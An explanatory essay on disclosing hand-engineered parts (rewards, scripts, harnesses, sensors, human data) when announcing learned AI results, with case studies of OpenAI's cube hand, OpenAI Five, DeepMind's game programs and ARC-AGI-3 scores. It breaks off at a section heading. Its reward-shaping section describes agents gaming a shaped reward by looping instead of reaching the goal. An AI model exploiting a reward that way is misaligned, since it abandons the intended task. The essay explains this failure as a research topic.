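# Disclosing hand-engineered components when announcing learned AI capabilities

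## What counts as learned and what counts as engineered

An AI system that learns acquires part of its behavior from data or from trial and error. The people who build it supply the rest: the goal of its training, the choices open to it, the software around it and sometimes code that makes some of the decisions. Laboratories usually describe the combined result with one verb, such as "learned" or "solved". OpenAI began its 2019 blog post *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* by stating that it had trained a pair of neural networks to solve the puzzle. One network moved the fingers and the other estimated where the cube was. A conventional program, Kociemba's algorithm, determined which face to turn next. OpenAI named the algorithm further down the post, but critics still accused the company of overstating its result, as *Cube Controversy* recounted.

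Using the algorithm was legitimate, because ordinary software can easily compute a solution and the hard part was turning the faces with one hand. The problem is that readers had to read well past the title to find out which part the networks had learned.

### How a system learns, and how it runs

The hand learned by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program (the agent) improves by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, the state, and picks an action. The policy is the learned rule that links the two, and researchers write it π(a|s), the probability of choosing action a in state s. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the policy so as to make the expected total

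G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

as large as possible, where r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

According to *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), the technical paper behind the post, the policy received a goal and estimates of the fingertip and cube positions about twelve times a second. Each time, it chose one of 11 possible adjustments for each of 20 joints. The reward had three terms: how much closer the cube had come to the goal since the last step, a bonus of 5 for reaching the goal, and a penalty of 20 for dropping the cube. Each training goal was a single move that a program generated at random, either a quarter turn of the top face or a flip of the whole cube. After roughly 13,000 years of simulated practice, the researchers tested the policy by having it control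 a physical hand holding a scrambled cube.

Engineered parts can be used in training, during the test, or in both. The reward was used only in training, so nobody could have seen it in the video. Kociemba's algorithm supplied the sequence of moves during the test itself.

A language model on its own only generates text, as Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* puts it, and needs a surrounding program, the harness, to turn that text into action. The harness sends the model a task and a list of tools. When the model outputs a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until the task ends or the budget runs out. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this cycle as the core logic of the company's command-line coding agent. A test of "an agent" therefore tests the harness and the model together, as Anthropic's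 *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says in its definitions.

Even a test without a harness needs some hand-engineered components. The benchmark in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) consists of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The Foundation announced that its official scores would use no harness, but a program still gave every model the same five-sentence instruction, carried its replies forward from turn to turn, and stopped it once it had used five times as many actions as the human baseline.

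### Six kinds of engineered component

An engineered component is any part of a system or its test that people designed or supplied for the task and that the system did not learn in training. No system learns everything, which complicates the last condition. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) wrote cognition as a function f(a, r, k, e), where a is built-in algorithms, r is built-in ways of representing things, k is built-in knowledge, and e is experience. A blank slate would set r and k to zero and a to almost nothing. Marcus noted that a can never be zero because, by the No Free Lunch theorem, every learner generalizes according to its initial algorithm, and no algorithm is best for all problems. Every learned result therefore depends on some engineering, but an announcement can still usefully separate out the engineering that people did for the task in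 question.

The first kind is the reward. Researchers can add rewards for intermediate steps, a technique called reward shaping. The cube's reward for getting closer to the goal is an example. An unshaped reward in chess would be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing in between. A shaped reward reflects its designer's idea of progress, and an agent can sometimes collect it without reaching the real goal.

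People also decide what the agent observes and which actions it may take (its action space). These choices can give the agent better information and leave it fewer decisions to make. They can differ widely even between systems from the same laboratory. DeepMind's early Atari player had the pixels of the screen, the score, and a joystick with a fire button, as Marcus noted. For AlphaZero, DeepMind's later system for chess, shogi and Go, the designers matched the network's inputs and outputs to the grid of the board and encoded them using the rules on castling, promotion and dropped pieces, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

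A scripted sub-policy is a fixed routine that makes some of the decisions in place of the learned policy. Similarly, when a driver presses the pedal in a car with anti-lock brakes, a routine decides when to release the wheels. For the robot hand, the scripted sub-policy was Kociemba's algorithm, which chose the Rubik's Cube moves. Scripts are hard to spot because the viewer sees one continuous performance.

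Human data covers the examples people provide for a system to imitate. It can account for an entire result. To show that a perfect score on its public games proves nothing, the ARC Prize Foundation released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human play.

The fifth kind is the harness, which includes the instructions, tools and error checks that people build around a model. A model with a good harness can do better than an equally able model without one. The instructions may include strategies for the specific test being run, and the Foundation warned that even a person's choice of which tools to include can raise a score without improving the model at anything else.

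The last two cases are expert advice and selection. A mathematician who tells a model which line of its proof fails is giving advice. A photographer who takes two hundred frames and exhibits one is selecting, as is a laboratory that runs a system many times and shows the best attempt (best-of-n selection). Anthropic distinguishes the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds from the chance that all of them do. If a system succeeds 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, while the chance that all ten succeed is about one in ten million. A video of one success therefore doesn't show whether the system is reliable. OpenAI handled this properly in the cube post, which gives success rates of 60% for scrambles that take 15 rotations to undo and 20% for the hardest ones.

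The line between these components and the model moves over time. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, prompting a model to reason step by step began as a third-party harness technique, and OpenAI later built the idea into its o1 model. A commercial model may also use tools on the company's servers, where outside testers can't see them. Whether a part counts as engineered therefore depends on the system and the date, and sometimes only the developer can tell.

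### Used, disclosed, and where

Arguments about announcements tend to conflate three questions: whether the system used a hand-engineered component, whether its developers disclosed it, and whether any disclosure appeared in the headline, the body of the announcement, the paper, an appendix, or a later document.

For Kociemba's algorithm the first two answers are yes, so it would be wrong to accuse OpenAI of concealing it. The problem is the third answer. OpenAI's post leaves the algorithm out of its title and first paragraph. The algorithm appears once under the heading "Our approach", and a footnote explains that the company concentrated on what machines still found difficult, perception and dexterous manipulation. The paper's abstract omits it too, but in describing the task Akkaya and colleagues state plainly that they used an existing solver and that the key problem was sensing and control.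 MIT Technology Review's headline, *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik’s Cube*, credits the hand with the whole feat. The article rightly stresses dexterity but never mentions the solver.

A headline has little room, so it can fairly leave out most components. Lack of room is a weaker defense of the verb in "Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand", because "Manipulating a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand" would have fitted in almost the same space.

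DeepMind's game-playing papers show the same gap between title and contents. The 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without records of human games, had "without human knowledge" in its title and "*tabula rasa*" (blank slate) in its abstract. Marcus objected that programmers had built in the rules, the board's structure and symmetries, and a tree search, which examines possible moves and replies. He argued that a naive reader of the abstract might conclude that the program had learned from experience everything it needed to play. The paper's conclusion does limit the claim to no knowledge "beyond basic rules", but that hardly covers the search. The AlphaZero paper, which followed within months, did better. Its section on domain knowledge lists five items, including the use of the rules inside the search, and states that the system used no others. Such a list answers the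 second question almost completely, though not for someone who reads only the title.

This duty to disclose exists because a machine might otherwise get credit for work people did. Journals and schools address the more familiar reverse concern, that a person will take credit for a machine's work, by asking human authors to declare their use of AI. A mathematical paper that a researcher and a model produce together can raise both concerns.

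### Why the engineered part matters

Knowing which parts of a system were engineered helps predict whether the method will transfer to a new task. OpenAI presented its cube training as a step toward general-purpose robots, and Marcin Andrychowicz, one of the researchers, told MIT Technology Review that the approach could bring robots into wide use. Dmitry Berenson, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, disagreed in the same article, saying that the tasks shared some components but each new one took "a huge amount of engineering". If Berenson was right, a buyer who wants a robot to load dishwashers should ask how much of that engineering would have to be redone.

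The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses around three of its public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not had access to. With one of these harnesses, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, it scored 0.0% both with and without the harness. These two games were picked to illustrate a pattern, so they are weak evidence about the average harness, but they show that a harness can bring a model to a near-perfect score on one game without improving its score on another.

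The engineered part also affects how fast AI appears to be advancing. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best official score was 0.50%. Later that year, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two results for the same new model: 62.7% with a standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for preserving hidden reasoning and condensing long conversations. Both scores show very fast progress. The gain from the second harness ranged from about 36 points at the maximum reasoning setting to about 80 at the low one. Readers would overestimate the bare model if they saw only the 99.9%, and underestimate what OpenAI's customers can get from it if they saw only the 62.7%. ARC Prize now reports and labels both results.

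Disclosing engineered components also credits the people behind them. Kociemba's algorithm was more than a decade old when the robot hand carried out its instructions. Among the AlphaGo Zero paper's seventeen authors, Marcus counted ten who had worked on the system's predecessor and one who had been European Go champion four times. Their knowledge of Go shaped the design, although the system was not trained on human games. A claim that a machine needed no human knowledge leaves such people out and misinforms any laboratory that hopes to repeat the result without them.

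### Which components an announcement must disclose

No announcement can list every component, so disclosure needs a test of which ones are material. A component must be disclosed if removing it would make the headline claim false or much weaker.

Without Kociemba's algorithm, the robot hand can still turn faces but cannot solve the cube, so the algorithm is material to the claim that it "solves" the cube. It would be immaterial to the claim that a robot hand can carry out a given series of turns. Akkaya and colleagues also reported putting the robot's cage on casters, but no version of the headline depends on that. For GPT-6 Astra, a headline of 99.9% needs to mention the harness, because the best score without OpenAI's features is 62.7%. A headline saying that the model far outscored the models of March would be true with either harness, so the harness could be described in the body of the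 text.

The more absolute a claim is, the more hand-engineered components affect whether it is true. "Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge" claims both mastery and the absence of human knowledge. The system might not have achieved mastery without its tree search, which Marcus considered vital, but because the search was hand-engineered, including it makes the claim of no human knowledge harder to support.

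A chess program without the rules of chess has no game to play, so "removing" a component is best read as replacing it with the plainest substitute that still lets the system run, such as a reward for winning only, the raw controls, or a bare loop that passes text back and forth. Researchers call this experiment an ablation, and it measures how much weaker the system becomes. "Much weaker" has no fixed threshold, but a fall from 99.9% to 62.7% clearly qualifies, and a fall of one point on the same test would not. If nobody has run the ablation, the developers have to estimate the effect. If they are in real doubt, they should disclose the component, because adding a sentence to the announcement takes little effort and an outsider may have no other way to find out.

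## Finding the engineered parts of a game-playing system

A reader can find the engineered components of a game-playing system by checking its reward, observations, actions, scripts, human data and match rules. OpenAI Five is a good first example because its developers described it in unusual detail. It played Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. Each player controls a character called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none.

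OpenAI introduced the system in a June 2018 blog post. OpenAI (2019) announced the victory on April 15 and promised a more technical analysis. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) published that analysis in December as *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

### A bot that "learned the game from scratch"

OpenAI announced a simpler predecessor to OpenAI Five in a short post, *Dota 2* (August 11, 2017). The company said the bot beat top professionals one-on-one and had "learned the game from scratch by self-play", meaning by playing against itself. It also said the bot used neither imitation of human players nor tree search.

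Five days later, OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) disclosed other kinds of help. The developers had listed a few dozen sets of items that the bot could buy and had picked one for its matches. They had separately trained its opening maneuver, in which a hero slows its own side's soldiers. They had rewarded the bot for basic measures of progress as well as for winning.

The developers also described "coaching" the bot during tournament week. After a professional beat it by buying an unusual item early, they added that purchase to the list. On Wednesday they joined two versions of the bot, using the older one only for the opening, and finished twenty minutes before the next opponent arrived. "From scratch" correctly implied that the bot had not studied human games, but readers of the first post could not have known how much people had adjusted it between matches.

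The day after that post, the outside researcher Irpan had to guess what the reward was (*Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, 2017). Irpan had fewer questions about the June 2018 post on OpenAI Five and was satisfied with its level of detail.

### The reward

In that June 2018 post, OpenAI explained that the reward consisted mostly of measures that human players use to judge how they are doing, such as net worth, kills and deaths. Berner and colleagues gave the weights eighteen months later, in an appendix. These are some of them:

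| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 |
| Death of the hero | −1 |
| Death of the team's courier | −2 |
| Each unit of gold gained | 0.006 |
| Each unit of experience gained | 0.002 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 |
| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 |

The penalty for killing an enemy looks like a mistake, but a kill also brings gold and experience, and the developers used the −0.6 to reduce the total. They scaled down every reward except the one for winning as the game went on, by a factor of 0.6 for every ten minutes. A barracks destroyed after half an hour therefore counted for about 1.3, while a win still counted for 5. They also subtracted the other team's average reward, and then mixed each hero's own reward ρ with the average ρ̄ of its team:

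r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

The developers called τ "team spirit". They kept it low early in training so that each hero could learn to fight, then raised it to 1, where all five heroes shared every reward equally. The heroes' apparent selflessness was therefore partly the result of a setting that people chose.

The team designed this reward at the start of the project, using its members' knowledge of Dota, and made only minor changes afterward. In a small training run, it also tried rewarding an agent only for winning or losing. Berner and colleagues measured skill on the TrueSkill scale, where a gap of about 8.3 points means the stronger player wins 80% of the time. The agent with the win-only reward reached 155, compared with about 100 for a hand-written bot and 254 for the version that beat OG. Self-play can teach a good deal of Dota without a shaped reward, though much more slowly. The run was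 too small to show whether such an agent could beat champions with more training.

### When a shaped reward teaches the wrong thing

Shaping can speed up learning, but it can also change what the agent learns to do. Suppose an agent starts in state A, from which it can move only to state B. From B it can return to A or move to the goal, G, which ends the task. Reaching G gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, and the discount γ is 0.9. Going straight to G has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, while moving between A and B forever has a return of 0, so the best policy is to go straight to G.

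Now suppose that a designer wants to encourage progress and adds a bonus of 1 each time the agent enters B. Going to G is now worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. The loop earns the bonus on every second step, so it is worth

1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26.

An agent that learns this task perfectly will never reach the goal. Researchers met the same problem in the 1990s, when they rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle toward a target and it learned to ride in circles.

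Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs of this kind to the form of the added reward and showed how to avoid them. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. The bonus for moving from one state to the next is then

F = γΦ(next) − Φ(current).

In the example, let Φ(B) = 1 and Φ(A) = Φ(G) = 0. Moving from A to B earns a bonus of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and going back to A earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. Because the second step is discounted, one trip around the loop is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0, and so is any number of trips. Moving from B to G earns the real reward of 1 and a bonus of −1, so the direct route is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × (1 − 1) = 0.9. Both values are the same as they were without the bonuses.

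The method works for any potential because the bonuses cancel. Along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, leaving a term that depends only on where the agent started. This term changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so it cannot change which policy is best.

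*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that if a designer adds a reward that does not have this form, the best policy for the new reward may be a poor one for the original task, unless the designer knows more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the result by describing all the changes to a reward that leave the best policies unchanged.

OpenAI Five's reward does not have the required form. Berner and colleagues wrote that they had modeled it "loosely" on potential-based shaping and that the guarantees did not apply. According to the table of weights, a hero keeps the reward for gold even after spending or losing the gold, so a hero that earns 100 gold, loses it and earns it again is rewarded twice, much as the agent in the example collects a bonus each time it enters B. The penalty for being in the wrong lane also departs from the required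 form, because it grows with every second and the hero gets nothing back for returning.

Without the guarantee, the policy that collects the most reward may not be the one that wins most often. The developers happened on a small instance of this while debugging, when one of them set 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero and the altered version won about 55% of its games against the original. The shaped reward had stayed about the same, which the developers believed was why training had missed the improvement. This doesn't cast doubt on the victory over OG, because the game's own rules decided who won.

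### Observations and actions

OpenAI Five received the state of the game as a list of numbers instead of looking at a screen. The list came through a programming interface for bots offered by Valve, the company that makes Dota 2. OpenAI reported a list of 20,000 numbers in June 2018, and Berner and colleagues reported about 16,000 for the later system. The numbers gave the position, health and other properties of up to 189 units. The developers chose to calculate some of them for the system, such as the distance from the hero to each unit and a map of the passable ground nearby. Hand-written code also estimated a few facts that a player has to infer, such as whether a unit was attacking the hero.

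The developers left out the screen because they wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and because drawing the picture in every training game would have multiplied the computation required. They acknowledged that the system received all this information at once, whereas a person has to click around the map and through menus to find it. They did not believe this significantly biased the comparison with human players, but they reported no experiment that measured the effect.

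Irpan thought the system's view of the game was far beyond any human's and did not object to this, but noted that it made cooperation between the heroes less surprising than it looked. The five networks had no channel for sending messages, but each received its teammates' positions and which of their abilities were recharging, so it could infer what they had just done.

The paper's log of changes records that on August 18, 2018, the developers removed "cheating" observations. The quotation marks are in the log, which does not explain the term. Two months earlier, OpenAI had described the observations as information that a human is allowed to access. The entry may refer to something trivial, but it shows why a dated list of changes is worth publishing.

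The system chose an action on every fourth frame of the game, or 7.5 times a second. In June 2018, OpenAI said the system's average reaction time was 80 milliseconds and acknowledged that this was faster than a human's. The next month, OpenAI increased the reaction time to 200 milliseconds and reported no evidence that this changed how the system played. The paper gives 217 milliseconds for the final system, compared with roughly 250 milliseconds for a typical human visual reaction.

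The developers also decided how to divide playing Dota into choices. At each step the network picked a basic action such as moving or attacking, a target from the list of units, a point on a nine-by-nine grid and a short delay. Hand-written filters first removed unavailable actions, such as using an ability that was still recharging. On average this left between 8,000 and 80,000 possible actions, depending on the hero. The developers gave teleporting its own output for choosing a target, because heroes teleport so rarely that the network would otherwise have learned little about where to go.

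### The scripted sub-policies

According to Berner and colleagues, OpenAI Five still used four scripted sub-policies when it beat OG. They controlled the order in which a hero improved its abilities, which items it bought, which of those items it kept ready for use, and where the courier went, a unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes. In a June 2018 post, OpenAI disclosed the scripts for abilities, purchases and the courier and explained that they came from its hand-written bot, but it did not mention the script that swapped items between a hero's active slots and its backpack.

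The team discussed that script in April 2019, in a Reddit question-and-answer session that a member, nadipity, opened after the match. A colleague posting as suchenzang explained that the system had learned to swap items reasonably well when the team let it, though no better than the script. In the last weeks before the match, training became unstable, and the team suspected that newly added actions had caused this. The team undid many changes and restarted from an earlier saved version, which also removed the learned item-swapping.

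Berner and colleagues gave a simpler reason for keeping the scripts, that the system had reached superhuman performance with them in place. The Reddit answer is more helpful for judging the result, because if a learned routine did about as well as the script for swapping items, the script probably did not matter much to the victory. The evidence is a forum comment without figures, but it comes from someone who worked on the system.

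The developers published no such comparison for purchases, which probably matter more. According to nadipity, the team tried different scripted purchases and compared the win rates, so people arrived at the final shopping lists by experimenting on the learned policy. The script also relied on the network, using its prediction of which heroes would end the game poorest to decide who should buy items for the whole team.

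An outsider can sometimes notice signs of how a learned policy interacts with a script. One Reddit user asked why the heroes placed four wards, which reveal part of the map, in the same spot. The developers could only theorize, but they said that a script bought the wards and that the heroes often used up unwanted items to make room for better ones. The heroes may have placed the wards together simply to get rid of them.

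In December 2018, partway through the project, the developers gave the policy control of a decision they had previously scripted, whether to pay to bring a dead hero straight back into the game. When they first tried handing over control all at once, the policy made worse decisions than the script had, and its overall strategy began to adapt to those mistakes. They succeeded by gradually increasing the share of training games in which the policy had control.

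A fifth engineered routine chose the system's heroes before the game, when the teams take turns picking. OpenAI Five had trained only on randomly chosen teams. For matches, the developers had the network estimate its chance of winning with each of the 4,900,896 possible pairs of teams. They then wrote a conventional search program that used these estimates to choose heroes, assuming the opponent would make the best replies. In the first game against OG, the humans' opening pick raised the system's estimated chance of winning from 52.8% to 65.1%. The choice of heroes can matter. OpenAI reported that in August 2018 the system lost a game after the audience deliberately gave it a bad team, though one game is weak evidence.

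### Human data and advice

OpenAI wrote in June 2018 that the system used "no human data" and did not start from recordings of human games. This was almost entirely true of the learned policy, but Berner and colleagues give one exception in an appendix footnote. The developers varied the scripted purchases during training to prepare the system for opponents who bought different things, and they drew some of the substitutes from records of what human players usually buy. The June post may have been accurate when OpenAI published it, since the developers kept changing the system.

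Human expertise also entered the system in other ways. The paper's acknowledgments thank one person for guides and item builds, and another for a strategy for saving money to bring back dead heroes. The phrase "no human data" is consistent with both contributions because it refers to recorded games, but readers may easily take it to mean that human players contributed nothing to the system.

### The rules of the match

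Restricting the game can make it easier to win. In June 2018 both teams had to play the same five heroes, and neither could use wards, become invisible or fight Roshan, a powerful neutral monster. OpenAI lifted those limits in July, but kept others, including a pool of 18 heroes and five invulnerable couriers. Each time, it published the list of restrictions, which is good practice. By the match against OG, the only remaining limits were a pool of 17 heroes out of the game's 117 and a ban on items that let a player control several units at once.

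According to nadipity, the team began the pool with heroes it thought would be easiest for the system to learn, such as those who attack from a distance and have simple abilities. A Dota player in the same thread calculated that 17 heroes allow 6,188 different teams of five, or 0.0037% of the number possible with all 117, and concluded that the system had not mastered Dota 2. Another user replied that learning the rest was only a matter of time and money.

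Some of OpenAI's own evidence supports the reply. In early training, an agent with a pool of 80 heroes learned only about 20% more slowly than one with 17. But when the developers tried to prepare up to 25 heroes for the final, play with the new ones reached only about the 95th percentile of human players in the time available, as OpenAI said when it announced the victory. The early-training result is therefore weak evidence that the system could reach champion-level play with every hero.

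Berner and colleagues reported that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of the 7,257 public games that followed. A footnote explains that 3,140 of the wins were games that the humans abandoned. Counting these as wins made little difference, since the win rate without them is still 99.0%, but readers can work that out only because the developers reported how many there were.

### What each document disclosed

| Component | Introduction, June 2018 | Victory announcement, April 2019 | Paper, December 2019 |
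|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped reward | Main terms | Not mentioned | All terms and weights |
| Observations | 20,000 numbers from the bot interface | Not mentioned | Full list, about 16,000 values |
| Action on every fourth frame | Disclosed | Not mentioned | Disclosed |
| Scripts for purchases, abilities and courier | Disclosed | Not mentioned | Described in detail |
| Script for swapping items | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Disclosed |
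| Program for choosing heroes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Described in an appendix |
| Human purchasing records | "No human data" | Not mentioned | Footnote in an appendix |
| Hero pool | Limited set of heroes | 17 heroes | 17 of 117 |

OpenAI disclosed a great deal, most of it before the victory. The April announcement was the weakest of the three documents, though the most people had reason to read it. Its headline, that OpenAI Five had defeated the world champions, is true of the whole system, scripts included, and needs only one qualification, the limited hero pool. The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that the victory "demonstrates that self-play reinforcement learning can achieve superhuman performance". This claim is about the learning method, so readers need to know about the scripted purchases and the shaped reward to judge it. One sentence in the April announcement,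 with a link to the June post, would have covered both.

### AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

The argument over DeepMind's board-game programs has been about wording more than missing information. The original AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at Go in 2016, learned partly by imitating human games. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used no human games, and "*tabula rasa*" referred to this change. Their networks began with random settings and learned by self-play.

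Much of the rest remained, including the rules, the board-shaped input and the tree search. The search kept statistics on how the moves it tried turned out, which let it produce better moves than the network would have chosen alone. The network then learned from those moves. The designers also used convolutional layers, which let a network recognize the same pattern wherever it appears. AlphaGo Zero's training used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position does not change its value. The designers left this out of AlphaZero because it would be wrong for chess, where pawns move in only one direction.

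Marcus used this list to argue that AlphaGo Zero's success came partly from what people had built in. He compared it with DeepMind's earlier Atari player, which had no built-in rules, no representation made for a particular game, no use of symmetries and no tree search. If the Atari player could not learn to play Go at the highest level, he reasoned, the built-in parts must explain some of the difference. He concluded that AlphaGo Zero showed the value of "building in the right stuff to begin with", the opposite of what the paper's title suggested. The question mattered to Marcus because other researchers, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, held that AI systems needed very little built-in structure.

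The argument is weak where it assumes that the Atari system would fail at Go. Marcus suspected that DeepMind had tried the experiment and not reported it, but he offered no evidence. The failure is plausible, but a test would have been far more convincing. Even if the Atari system did fail, the comparison would not show which of the missing parts mattered, because the two systems differed in several ways.

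A defender of DeepMind can reply that most of these parts are general. Convolutional layers are standard in image recognition, and the same tree search was used for three different games, so neither contains much knowledge about Go. The AlphaGo Zero paper also disclosed the others, listing the rules, the board-shaped input and the symmetries among the domain knowledge that the program used. Marcus responded to the claim that the parts are general by arguing that people used their knowledge of the games to decide which parts to keep for chess and which to drop.

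The reply is a sufficient answer to any charge of concealment. But the phrase "without human knowledge" in the title is still inaccurate, because the rules and symmetries of Go are human knowledge, even if they can be stated briefly. The title could have said "without human games", which is accurate and just as short.

### AlphaStar

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, relied much more on human data than OpenAI's Dota system did. (Marcus had earlier used the name "AlphaStar" for the three board-game programs together.) A StarCraft player has to decide which buildings and units to produce and in what order, which is similar to deciding which items to buy in Dota. OpenAI scripted the item purchases, while DeepMind conditioned the policy during training on statistics from human replays, as Berner and colleagues noted.

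DeepMind described the procedure in *Nature* in October 2019. The network first learned to imitate human players from recorded games. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the researchers gave the agent extra reward for following the build order and mix of units from a human game. This kept it trying strategies that people had already found useful. Such help is harder to detect than a script, because by the end of training the human strategies are part of the learned policy, and a viewer could not tell them from strategies the program had discovered.

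The dispute over fairness was about what the program could see and how fast it could act. In the matches that DeepMind showed in January 2019, AlphaStar beat two professionals by five games to none each. The version that played them saw all the visible parts of the map at once, while a human player sees one screenful at a time. A new version that had to move a camera then lost a live match to one of the same professionals.

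DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged fewer actions per minute than its opponents. Critics answered that the average hid short bursts of speed, and that in the decisive battles the program had directed its units faster and more precisely than a person could. A commenter in nadipity's Reddit thread called its unit control "impossible". Irpan had argued in 2017 that speed helps much more in StarCraft, where a player commands a whole army and can benefit from thousands of actions a minute, than in Dota, where a player controls one hero.

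For the version described in *Nature*, DeepMind made the program use a camera view and capped it at 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. Under these conditions, which a professional player endorsed in the paper, the program ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. The cap addresses much of the complaint about bursts because it applies to every five-second period instead of the whole game. It does not limit precision, and the program still received lists of units and their properties instead of finding them in an image.

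## Finding the engineered parts of a robot demonstration

People can help a robot in more ways than they can help a program that plays a video game, because the robot has to measure its surroundings while the program can read every unit's position from the game itself. They can add sensors, prepare the objects and the room, or control the robot's arms from off camera. OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand is a good first case because its developers documented nearly every part, yet critics still disputed whether the public could tell which parts were learned.

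### Planner, sensors, fingers and simulation

Kociemba's algorithm supplied a list of face turns. Akkaya and colleagues found that the hand could turn the top face far more easily than any other, so they converted each turn into a flip that brought the required face to the top, followed by a turn of that face. The network received these steps as goals, one at a time. Irpan (2019) argued that the solver made none of the manipulation easier, and noted that other researchers had already trained a program to work out the moves. If OpenAI had used a learned planner instead, the hand would still have had to perform the same manipulation.

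Sensing took much more engineering. A second network estimated the cube's position and orientation from three camera feeds, and a motion-capture system tracked lights on the fingertips. The system also required the angle of each of the cube's six faces, which the developers obtained in two ways. In most experiments, they used a modified Xiaomi Giiker cube, a commercial toy with electronics inside. The original reports its face angles over Bluetooth only in steps of 90 degrees, so they rebuilt the inside to track them to within about 5 degrees. In the other setup, the network also estimated the face angles from the camera images. The developers cut a corner out of each center sticker so that the network could detect which way each face was turned, and hand-written code combined the network's estimates into a running record.

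The network that moved the fingers was the learned part, and it did more than repeat fixed motions. When the hand accidentally turned the wrong face, the network usually turned it back and carried on. In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average and later ones about 4. When the developers erased the network's short-term memory partway through a trial, it slowed down and then recovered, which is good evidence that it was adjusting to the particular hand and cube as it went.

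The network learned all this in simulation. A network trained in only one simulated world usually fails on a real robot, because no simulator models friction and contact exactly. Developers can reduce this problem by varying the simulation at random, but they have to choose how much to vary it. OpenAI automated that choice. Training began in a single simulated world. A program repeatedly set one property, such as the size of the cube, to the edge of its current range and tested the network. The program widened the range if the network performed well and narrowed it if the network performed badly. By the end, gravity varied from 6 to 14 meters per second squared.

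Akkaya and colleagues went too far when they wrote in their blog post that randomization "removes the need for domain knowledge". People still decided which properties to vary, and they built the simulator. They rounded the edges of the simulated cube's pieces because perfectly square ones made the cube too hard to turn, and they added tendons and pulleys to the simulated fingers to match the real ones. Irpan noted that, according to the paper's appendix, improving the model of the hand raised the average from 4.8 face rotations to 14.3. His description seems fairer: randomization replaces some of the engineers' design time with computing time.

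### What the success rates measured

The developers tested each version of the system ten times on the physical hand. To save labor, they started with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, reasoning that this is as hard as solving it. Every trial used the same randomly chosen sequence of 26 quarter turns and 17 flips. A trial ended early if the hand dropped the cube or spent 128 seconds on one step.

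| Training | Source of face angles | Average steps completed | At least half the sequence | Full sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen randomization, two weeks | Sensors in cube | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic randomization, two weeks | Sensors in cube | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic, several months | Sensors in cube | 17.8 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Automatic, several months (best version) | Sensors in cube | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
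| Same best version | Cameras | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

OpenAI's figures of 60% and 20% come from the same ten trials, shown in the fourth row. Six trials got at least halfway, which the developers equated with solving a cube that needs 15 rotations, and two of those six finished. With so few trials, the standard 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about 26% to 88% for the 60% figure and from about 3% to 56% for the 20% figure. Exxact's *Timeline & Review of OpenAI's Robotic Hand Project* (2019), an otherwise favorable blog post by a computer supplier, also criticized the small number of trials and added that a single fixed sequence gave too little variety.

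The success rate for an ordinary scramble is probably between 20% and 60%. Almost all cubes need fewer than the maximum of 26 quarter turns, so 20% is probably too low, but most need more than 15, so 60% is probably too high. Irpan took 60% to be the rate for average scrambles, which was too generous.

In the last two rows, the same network completed fewer than half as many steps on average with cameras alone as it did with the sensors. The gap is about 2.3 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The sensors were therefore material to both success rates OpenAI announced.

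The post gives those rates in its fourth paragraph but omits the number of trials and the fact that the rates depended on the sensors. Much further down, it lists the Giiker cube and its "built-in sensors" among several prototypes, which it describes as stepping stones toward a regular Rubik's cube. A reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had stopped using the sensors by the time it measured the 60% rate.

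### The dispute over "solving"

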